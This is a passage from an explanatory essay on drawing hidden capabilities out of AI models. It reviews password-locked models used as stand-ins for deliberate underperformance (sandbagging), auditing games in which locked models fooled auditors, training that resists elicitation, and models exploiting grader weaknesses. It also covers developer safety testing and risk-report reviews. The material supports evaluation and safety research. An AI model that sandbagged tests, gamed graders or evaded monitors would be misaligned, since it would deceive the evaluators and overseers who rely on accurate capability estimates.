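In the tuning experiments on image and video generators, nobody knew for certain what the generators could already do, so it was unclear exactly how much they had learned from tuning. With language models, researchers can remove that uncertainty by hiding an ability themselves. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password, then test which methods recover the ability without the password.

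These password-locked models stand in for models that deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare the danger to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. An AI company could train a model to look harmless to auditors, or a capable model with aims of its own could hold back during tests. The hidden phase in Park and colleagues' circle model arose in ordinary training, without any such intention, but it poses a similar problem for testers.

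### How to build and score a locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues start with a strong model of about 7 billion parameters and a weaker one. They collect answers from both, then fine-tune the strong model on two kinds of example:

prompt → the weak model's answer

password + prompt + password → the strong model's answer

The locked model imitates the weak one unless the password is present. The researchers first teach the weak model to attempt the task, so that the locked model's mistakes look like real failures. They then try to unlock the model without the password.

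Each locked model therefore comes with two reference scores, one without the password and one with it. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, combine them into a measure of recovery:

R = (elicited score − locked score) / (password score − locked score)

If a model answers 20% of questions correctly when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after an attempt to unlock it, R is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.75. The denominator is the elicitation gap, whose size is known here but has not been known in any experiment on a generator.

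Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so a prompt that contains a French dictionary wouldn't show that a model can translate French. Their definition deliberately leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out.

### How many demonstrations it takes

They hid four abilities and tried to recover each by fine-tuning on good demonstrations, repeated many times. Most demonstrations came from sources other than the locked model's best answers, because a real tester wouldn't know what those answers look like.

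| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden ability | Source of demonstrations | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Explaining a bug in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Reference explanations | Few, but full performance never returned |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Correct answers | A few hundred |

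Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole program or proof is more informative than a single answer letter, and harder to memorise. The model's bug explanations probably fell short because it couldn't imitate the style of the reference explanations well. When the demonstrations came from the strong model itself, all four abilities returned almost completely.

Unlocking one ability often unlocked others. The researchers locked a single model on both code and mathematics, and demonstrations of one also raised its score on the other, even when each had its own password. The effect was less consistent between subjects in the multiple-choice test, and demonstrations from a subject that wasn't locked had little effect. A tester may therefore not need examples of the dangerous task itself, but would need examples of another task that the lock covers.

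### When good demonstrations are missing

Nobody can write good demonstrations of abilities beyond those of human experts. Greenblatt and colleagues imitated this situation by tuning the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models then outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below what they had with the password, and adding demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens any conclusion drawn from a low score.

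If testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems in each round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability for code and bug explanations, but did much worse on mathematics. There, the locked model imitated a model with 1 billion parameters that rarely solved a problem. If a model solves one problem in 10,000, a round of 640 answers has only a 6% chance of containing a correct one.

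*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) combines fine-tuning on a weaker model's demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning breaks the model's habit of underperforming, so the model produces enough good answers for reinforcement learning to build on. Across mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, neither method was reliable alone, and reinforcement learning by itself almost always led the model to exploit weaknesses in the grading. The combination stopped working when the model could tell training from real use, because the model could then perform well in training and underperform afterwards. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that developers can train some models to resist having their abilities drawn out by reinforcement learning.

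### The Elicitation Game and its ranking

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game*. They locked versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and also locked models on programming problems. They added a second protection, called circuit breaking, to some of the models. It trains the network's middle layers to produce activations unlike the original ones when the password is absent, which makes the hidden ability harder to reach.

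They ranked fine-tuning first. Two prompting methods also worked fairly well on the multiple-choice questions: few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, and prefilling, which supplies the beginning of the model's answer. Activation steering did not work. On the programming problems, only methods that trained the weights recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the same kinds of locked Mistral model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in their tests. Random guessing would score about 25%.

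| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Here both prompting methods beat fine-tuning on the ordinary locks, probably because of the tuning data. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and used only four in their main comparison of tuning methods. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions. In another set of experiments, on eleven locked models, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap. So fine-tuning can be the best method overall and still do much worse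 than prompting when the demonstrations are few or come from the wrong test.

Niyigaba and colleagues also recovered hidden ability by tuning only certain attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. They chose heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperformed. Training small corrections in those heads alone raised the locked instruct model's score to 51.6%, more than twice LoRA's. They found the heads without the password, using prefilled answers as a substitute for honest behaviour.

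Prompting had unpredictable effects across models. In a separate test, Niyigaba and colleagues told ordinary models to answer badly, then added five solved examples. Qwen3-32B's MMLU score rose from 27% to 73%, while Mistral-24B's fell from 24% to 16%.

Noise did poorly in the table, but *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2025) reports that it restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a much larger model. Randomly changing the weights is supposed to disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability. Mistral Large underperformed without being told to, but it had not been trained with a password lock, which may be why the noise worked.

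### Why steering failed, and a version that works

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got a different result for steering by changing how they edited the activations. They first find the direction v that runs from the average activation of the locked model to its average with the password present. Then they replace each activation h with

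h − (h · v)v + tv

where v has length 1 and t is the average position along v when the model answers honestly. Ordinary steering adds the same amount wherever the activation starts. This edit removes the current position along v and puts the honest one in its place.

In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the activation's position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was honest. Accuracy hardly changed until the edit had moved the activation about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then it rose steeply. Setting the position to zero covered only 29% of the distance and recovered about a third of the gap on average. The lock therefore has a threshold, and an edit in the right direction can fail because it is slightly too small.

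Le and colleagues recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven locked models with up to 32 billion parameters by applying the full edit at five well-chosen layers. Fine-tuning recovered about as much. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, Le's team recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for the two Mistral versions, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

However, the researchers found the honest position by running the model with the password, and a tester who has the password doesn't need this method. Without information from the password, the method recovered only about 28%. A direction found on school science questions also worked on hazardous biology, but the direction depends on how the researchers created the lock. One found in a model that was only told to answer badly recovered almost nothing from a model with a trained lock.

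The method failed on models trained with circuit breaking. On Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, the edit lowered performance slightly, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. On the circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, apparent recovery was 89% when the researchers only checked which answer letter the model rated most likely. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and real recovery was 35%. As with the image generators, the measured ability depended heavily on the readout.

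Tan and colleagues traced the difference to where in the network the lock acts. In an ordinary locked model, early layers encode whether to underperform, and a later layer uses this information to determine the answer. An edit at a single layer between the two restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. A circuit-broken model rewrites its activations across many layers, so the effect of a single edit does not last. The team could still unlock it by storing what the attention layers compute from the password and inserting that into later runs, though this again requires information from the password.

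### An auditing game with larger models

Testers in these studies knew the models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task more realistic. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were underperforming and on which tests. Two of the five, called Cedar and Oak, were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B, trained to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on cybersecurity puzzles. Oak's password was a change in the indentation of the list of available tools.

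Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They wrote that Cedar was the only one fit for release. Prompting misled them most, because irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the harmless models' scores as much as useful prompts raised Cedar's. Once they could train the models, they identified Cedar as hiding an ability, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because they ran out of time.

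Fine-tuning was much better at removing a lock than at detecting one. Training on a single correct demonstration from a test raised both locked models' scores on that test to at least the level they reached with the password. But a harmless model also gained 10 points on a science test after training on one demonstration, so an improvement alone doesn't show that a model was hiding an ability.

Demonstrations from other tests worked only on the broad lock. One science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the cybersecurity puzzles by 17 points, while demonstrations from other tests barely raised Oak's. Oak's result fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that demonstrations from outside the locked set do little. It also gives less reason to hope that testers can measure a dangerous ability by tuning a model on a harmless one.

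Oak's results also show that tuning can overestimate how much ability a lock hides. The password raised Oak's score on the puzzles by 13 points, while tuning on one demonstration raised it by 35. The other 22 points may be new learning, or ability that the password didn't restore. Without the password score, an auditor would have estimated the hidden ability at almost three times the amount measured with the password. Taylor and colleagues found a clearer case in noughts and crosses, where one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so the models only had to repeat the winning moves. For a developer who wants to use a tuned score as an upper limit on a model's abilities, an overestimate is less worrying than an underestimate, but it makes the score a poor measure of what the model could do before tuning.

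### Suppressed abilities and abilities never expressed

A locked model either gave good answers in ordinary text before it was locked, or learned to give them while learning the lock. Training suppressed those answers in most situations. One demonstration is often enough to unlock the model, probably because it only has to return the model to a way of answering that it already has. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to unlock because the training made the strong answers especially prominent.

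They tested part of this concern with very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned the functions first and the lock later. But even the models locked from the start had practised giving correct answers whenever the password was present, so they had always used the ability to produce outputs.

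An image generator may never have had a way to output its depth information directly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses depth internally to lay out a scene, but it was trained only to produce the finished picture. To get a depth map from such a model, tuning has to connect the internal information to the output pixels and establish what the colours mean. Du and colleagues used 250 labelled images to extract surface normals. That number isn't directly comparable with one demonstration of a coding problem, but it fits the idea that the generator has more to learn than a language model trained to hide an ability.

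Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model learns in tuning. They point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical scores before any training. Their measure adds up, over the training examples, how much worse the model predicted each answer before training on it than the final model predicts new answers:

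EDL = sum over examples of (loss before training on the example − final test loss)

If the losses on four successive examples are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final model's average loss on new examples is 0.5 bits, the excess description length (EDL) is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0, or 2 bits. A small EDL alongside a large improvement suggests that training mostly brought out an ability the model already had. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that in such cases a few bits from a single example can bring out much of a language model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap.

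The measure is harder to apply to generators. Donoway and colleagues show that a model appears to learn rapidly early in training because it is learning the output format, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. A tester can do that with a sentence such as "The answer is 7" by ignoring the first three words, but in a depth map every pixel's colour depends on both the format and the answer. Relabelling FLUX.2's regions separated the two, but doing so required the correct answers.

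Some generators resemble the locked models more than others do. Qwen-Image had trained on depth maps, so a prompt or a little tuning may only have to bring back an output that the model has already produced. For a generator trained only on pictures, success at unlocking language models is weak evidence that the same methods would work. If one demonstration failed to get a depth map from that generator, the failure would be a poor reason to conclude that it can't judge depth.

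## What developers test before release

Google published the model card for Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, five months before Gabeur and colleagues showed how well a tuned version could judge depth and surface direction. A model card, or system card, is a developer's description of a model, its known limits and its testing. The table shows which tests Google and OpenAI describe for four leading generators.

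| Generator | Quality of pictures or video | Dangerous capabilities | How testers looked for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | Human comparisons on 16 kinds of task | Results for the underlying language model | Tests of Gemini 3 Pro |
| Veo 3 | Human comparisons | Self-replication, tool use, cybersecurity, weapons | Generated videos |
| GPT-Image-2 | None described | Biology | Generated images, judged by an expert |
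| Sora 2 | None described | None described | – |

The documents for these four generators mention no tests of depth estimation, surface normal estimation or segmentation, and no tests of the models after fine-tuning for a new use.

### What the cards cover

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports tests of Nano Banana Pro, whose formal name is Gemini 3 Pro Image. Human raters compared its output with that of four other generators, and it came first on all 16 kinds of task. On infographics, its Elo rating was 1268, against 1087 for GPT-Image-1. By the usual Elo formula, raters should prefer Nano Banana Pro's picture about 74% of the time. These ratings measure what people like to look at. Zuo and colleagues' tests of photo repair showed that attractive pictures can be inaccurate, so high ratings are weak evidence of how well a generator perceives.

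For severe risks, the card gives the result for Gemini 3 Pro, the language model the generator is based on. The language model reached none of the critical capability levels in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Tests of the language model are reasonable evidence about knowledge the generator inherited from it, but weaker evidence about anything the generator gained while learning to make pictures.

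Google's card also lists "3D reasoning" and occasional confusion between left and right among the generator's weaknesses. Yet after tuning, the same model had the lowest average surface-normal error in Google's own comparison. A model may draw muddled scenes and still be able to measure geometry in a photograph, so a reader who judged the model's geometric ability from the card would have underestimated it.

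Google looked for dangerous capabilities in Veo 3 more directly. According to its technical report, *Veo*, testers tried to generate video lessons in basic cybersecurity, viral clips that could raise money, and footage for training harmful robots. They found little evidence of risk. Veo 3 was poor at writing legible text, and it tended to cut between dramatic camera angles, which made realistic coercive videos hard to produce. In the weapons tests, it could not render the relevant physics or equipment accurately.

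These are good reasons to think that Veo 3's videos would be of little use to an attacker, but they are much weaker evidence about what the network encodes. King and colleagues got accurate indoor depth from Veo 3's activations, and neither bad lettering nor dramatic camera work would hinder someone using the model that way. Google has kept the same approach for at least one later model, Veo 3.1 Lite. Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the safety evaluation method and reports no regression.

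OpenAI's tests concentrate on harmful content. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-Image-2, the company generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged that 685 of the images did, and OpenAI's filters caught 658 of those. For Sora 2, OpenAI generated the test videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the filters blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of the unsafe videos, depending on the category. OpenAI used this altered model to bring out worse behaviour, but it was measuring the filters and not the model's abilities.

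OpenAI handled two severe risks differently in the GPT-Image-2 card. It set cybersecurity aside without testing, arguing that an image model can't write and run code. For biology, it prompted the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few accurate enough to possibly help, and OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology. An image model can't do laboratory work either, so OpenAI could have used a similar argument to skip the biology test.

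OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes testing image generation with questions written for language models. OpenAI told the generator to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, and graders marked only the answer. Neither of the two models tested crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold in cybersecurity or biology, though the company kept the biology safeguards as a precaution.

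This is a clever way to examine an image generator, but like every readout, it can miss abilities the model has. A model that works out the right answer but garbles the lettering gets no credit. The card contains no scores and no comparison with the same questions answered in text or by a fine-tuned copy, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge how much the picture format lowered the models' performance.

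Google and OpenAI keep the weights of all four generators private, so an ordinary customer can't repeat what Gabeur and colleagues did. That is a fair reason to leave fine-tuned use out of these documents, as long as the weights stay secure and neither company sells tuning as a service. It doesn't justify leaving out abilities that only need an unusual prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says people make 4 billion pictures a week with its image tools. If one request in ten million contained the right wording, that wording would turn up 400 times a week.

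### Safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

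The highest score for measuring and evaluating risk was 39%, the lowest top score among the four parts, and the median was 17%. More important for hidden abilities, most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already thought of. Their frameworks list risk categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and testers look for abilities in those categories. Better elicitation helps only with abilities that someone has thought to test, and nobody had thought to test picture generators for depth estimation.

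These scores are based on written promises, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they promised. They graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement, so small differences between companies mean little.

The frameworks now have some legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, from July 2025, their elicitation must also at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve. The methods it lists include fine-tuning and better prompts and tools.

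This standard is sensible because it matches the strength of the test to the strength of the attacker. It implies that developers should test a model with downloadable weights by fine-tuning it, since anyone can do the same. The developer of a closed generator could reasonably argue that the relevant misusers can only prompt it. These duties also apply only if a model counts as a systemic risk, which an image generator may not. A developer could therefore comply fully with the Code and never learn that its generator can produce surface normals.

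Outside research doesn't reliably fill the gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of published evaluations of language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on models with an optional reasoning mode reported whether it was on. Readers of the rest can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or the way it was tested.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

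OpenAI has made the fullest attempt to test a model as an attacker might use it. Before releasing the weights of its language model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Earlier open releases had mostly been judged by how often the model refused unsafe requests, but a few hours of training can remove those refusals.

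OpenAI's researchers first described the attacker as a technically skilled group with good training software, its own data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools.

The developers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss on general benchmarks. For biology, they trained it further on specialist questions while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, with a command line and a browser that blocked pages containing the solutions. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

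Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its High threshold. The comparison with the open-weight models shows what the release would add to what anyone could already download, while the comparison with o3 places the tuned model relative to a known point on OpenAI's scale.

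In biology, the gap between the released and tuned models was large. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The tuned model remained worse than experts at spotting errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

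In cybersecurity, the tests found almost no hidden ability. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Having the model imitate successful solutions or choose among several possible next steps added at most four percentage points. An extrapolation suggests the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of them. Most failures came from general bad habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. More practice on hacking puzzles won't fix those habits in a model that has already had long training in using tools.

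The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to existing risks, and OpenAI released it. The training probably both revealed existing abilities and taught new ones, since most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, while some came from new training data. The distinction hardly matters for judging misuse, since an attacker with the same budget could do the same.

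The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it underestimated how dangerous those already were and probably overestimated the risk gpt-oss would add. However, a better-organised attacker might get further than the team did, because the team used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

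The o3 comparison also provides a smaller margin of safety than it seems to. If the tuned model roughly equals o3 on outside tests, its safety depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, and the company was by then treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each developer shows only that its release adds little to the last one, the small increases can eventually add up to something dangerous.

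Even this study tested only for capabilities in OpenAI's framework, and it covered just two of the three categories. It left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from the threshold and the team thought a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. The four generators' documents contain nothing comparable for the two categories it covered.

### When the safety argument is that the model can't

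How much an elicitation gap matters depends on what else is keeping people safe. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it isn't disposed to, or that safeguards would stop it. If the last two arguments are sound, underestimating what the model can do causes limited damage.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed Anthropic's case that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, which looked weak to them, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

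Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows the same dependence. Its argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. The first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

Relying on a capability estimate is awkward here because the estimate must hold even if the model is misaligned, and a misaligned model is the kind most likely to underperform on purpose. In a study by Taylor and colleagues, a model trained to underperform fooled auditors until they could fine-tune it.

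Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had no new measurements. METR had tested one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, in June, and that test shows how hard it is to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a limit quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit with those 38 tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

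In November, METR reviewed a different part of the risk report with far more access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. A low-risk conclusion can hold despite some doubt about the capability estimate behind it, as it did here. But if the main reason for calling models safe is that they aren't capable enough, a test that underestimates them by a wide margin makes the safety conclusion wrong too.

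### Free specialist tools

A depth map is still not dangerous. Anyone who wants to estimate depth or outline objects can download a specialist model such as Depth Anything or SAM 3. These models are free and often more accurate than a large generator, and for depth they are also hundreds of times faster. Nano Banana Pro's hidden abilities would therefore add almost nothing for someone who wants to misuse a drone, and a developer with limited time for safety tests would be right to spend it on other risks.

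Developers themselves reason this way. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) plays down the model's deepfakes partly because dedicated tools make better ones, and Wallace and colleagues apply the same logic when they compare their model with other open models. This reasoning is sound for a release decision, which should depend on what the release changes.

For depth and segmentation, I think the objection simply succeeds.

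However, this argument holds only if the comparison uses the generator at its best. Someone who judged Nano Banana Pro's surface normals by prompting alone would have ranked it far behind the specialists, although the tuned version slightly beat the specialist Lotus-2 on average. Their conclusion about danger would still have been right, because Lotus-2 is nearly as good, but it would have rested on a false estimate of the generator's ability. Specialists also don't always match the generator, and they did poorly on manga.

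The method of testing carries over to more serious cases. Underestimating a model would matter for any dangerous ability that only scarce and expensive experts can provide today. Examples include breaking into well-defended networks without a skilled operator, working out why a hazardous laboratory procedure keeps failing, and running weeks of AI research unaided. The closest perceptual skill is probably understanding unfamiliar surroundings well enough to guide a machine towards something described only in words, which takes general knowledge as well as a depth map.

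The perception experiments don't prove that such abilities are hidden in current models. Intensive training by Wallace and colleagues revealed little additional hacking skill but much more skill in biology. They could tell the two cases apart only because they had run the training. Such training need not take many resources, as Jadon and colleagues' adaptor for FLUX.2 showed.

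## How elicitation results bound what a model can do

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss as an attacker with millions of dollars might use it. A customer of Nano Banana Pro has only a text box. No single score describes what a model can do for both of them, so it helps to define a model's capability at a budget:

C(B) = the best score that any method costing at most B can get from the model on a given task

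The budget B covers data, computing power, skill and access. It's hard to exchange one of these for another. For example, money can't easily buy access to weights that a developer keeps secure.

C(B) can't fall as B grows, because someone with a larger budget can still choose a method that needs less. A method that uses more of the budget can still do worse than one that uses less. In Du and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning gave less accurate surface normals than LoRA, which made it a poor use of the budget but didn't lower C(B).

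The amount of training needed to bring out an ability also varies between models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 worked examples brought out substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter language model. The same training produced small gains or losses in versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. If a method doesn't improve a small model, a developer therefore can't assume that the method will fail on a large one.

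### Lower and upper bounds

If a method stays within budget B, its score, if accurate, is a lower bound on C(B), because the best method within that budget does at least as well. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, so the tester should choose the prompt on one set of images and score it on another.

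To establish an upper bound, evaluators must also argue that no other method within the budget would do better. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can't establish such a bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team later gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71%.

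Failed tests can't prove that an ability is absent, but they can make it less likely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much less. Kaur applies it to harmful outputs, but the reasoning also works for abilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a method brings out the ability if the model has it, and q₀ the chance that it appears to do so if the model doesn't. After n independent failures, the odds that the model has the ability change by a factor of

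((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failure divides the odds that the model has the ability by nine. A tester who began at 50% should drop to 10%. With a weak method, where q₁ is only 0.2 and q₀ is still 0.1, the same tester should drop only to 47%.

Testers can estimate q₁ using password-locked models, by counting how often a method recovers an ability they know is there. The estimate may be too high for real models, which may be harder to unlock. Repeated failures also count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Ten prompts that all leave out the colour code for surface normals could fail for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than one prompt.

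Kaur concludes that failed tests, however many, are almost no evidence that a model is incapable under every possible method. A claim that covers only methods within a given budget is easier to support.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two aims of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous a person could make a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model might become in ordinary use, without anyone trying to make it dangerous, because something in its inputs unlocks behaviour it didn't show in testing.

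To estimate what attackers could do with a model, a developer hires a red team to play their part. The estimate holds if the team is at least as capable as the attackers. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. Both groups can read the same published research, so a new public method doesn't put the team at a disadvantage.

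This argument applies to a fixed situation. It fails for open weights over several years, because no red team can match everything the machine-learning community might invent. For closed models, Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can have an advantage over attackers, such as permission to fine-tune, but testers lose this advantage if someone steals the weights.

To estimate what the model might do by itself, a developer has to consider whether it underperformed in the test. It may have underperformed deliberately, out of a learned reluctance to do harm, or because it was imitating a person who would do the task less well. One approach is to prompt a version trained to help with any request. The developer must then argue that the list of possible causes is complete enough, that the training removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely.

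The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works only if the model would also underperform on the training examples, if the training penalises it for doing so, and if the penalty changes its behaviour. Suppose a developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model underperforms only on colluding with the AI system that monitors it, and that is one of the test tasks, the training may never correct the underperformance.

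Human demonstrations can also be a poor guide to a model's best strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training the agents to work like the experts could make them perform worse.

There is no sign that image generators fail at depth maps on purpose, so human-bounding elicitation, which estimates what people can get a model to do, is more relevant to them. For an AI agent that works unsupervised for hours, evaluators also need to estimate what the model itself can do, and that estimate is much harder to defend.

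### How missing tests lower the estimate

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when a set of tests has gaps. They put danger on a single scale and take the highest level that a model demonstrates as the estimate, ŷ. If the model's real level is y, the chance that the estimate is no higher than x is

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

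Here r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. The bias is the average estimate minus the real level, E[ŷ] − y. It can't be positive, because the model assumes that tests for dangers beyond the real level always fail. With a constant detection rate k, the average estimate soon settles about 1/k below the real level.

In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the developer wants to know when a model passes level 5. A constant rate of 0.5 reproduces the published result. At that rate, the average estimate for a model at level 10 is 8.0, and there is an 8% chance, e^(−0.5 × 5), that the tests fail to show it has passed level 5.

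Now suppose the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built good tests for the more severe dangers. The average estimate drops to 5.4, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 41%, although the model is as dangerous as before.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between severe dangers and those close to the current estimate. They find that when all the effort goes into the most severe dangers, the estimate lags far behind while models are still below the level where the good tests start.

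Like a missing test, a weak elicitation method lowers the detection rate for any ability it can't bring out. A single scale also oversimplifies real abilities. Nano Banana Pro, for example, produced good masks but failed at surface normals.

### When it matters whether tuning taught the ability

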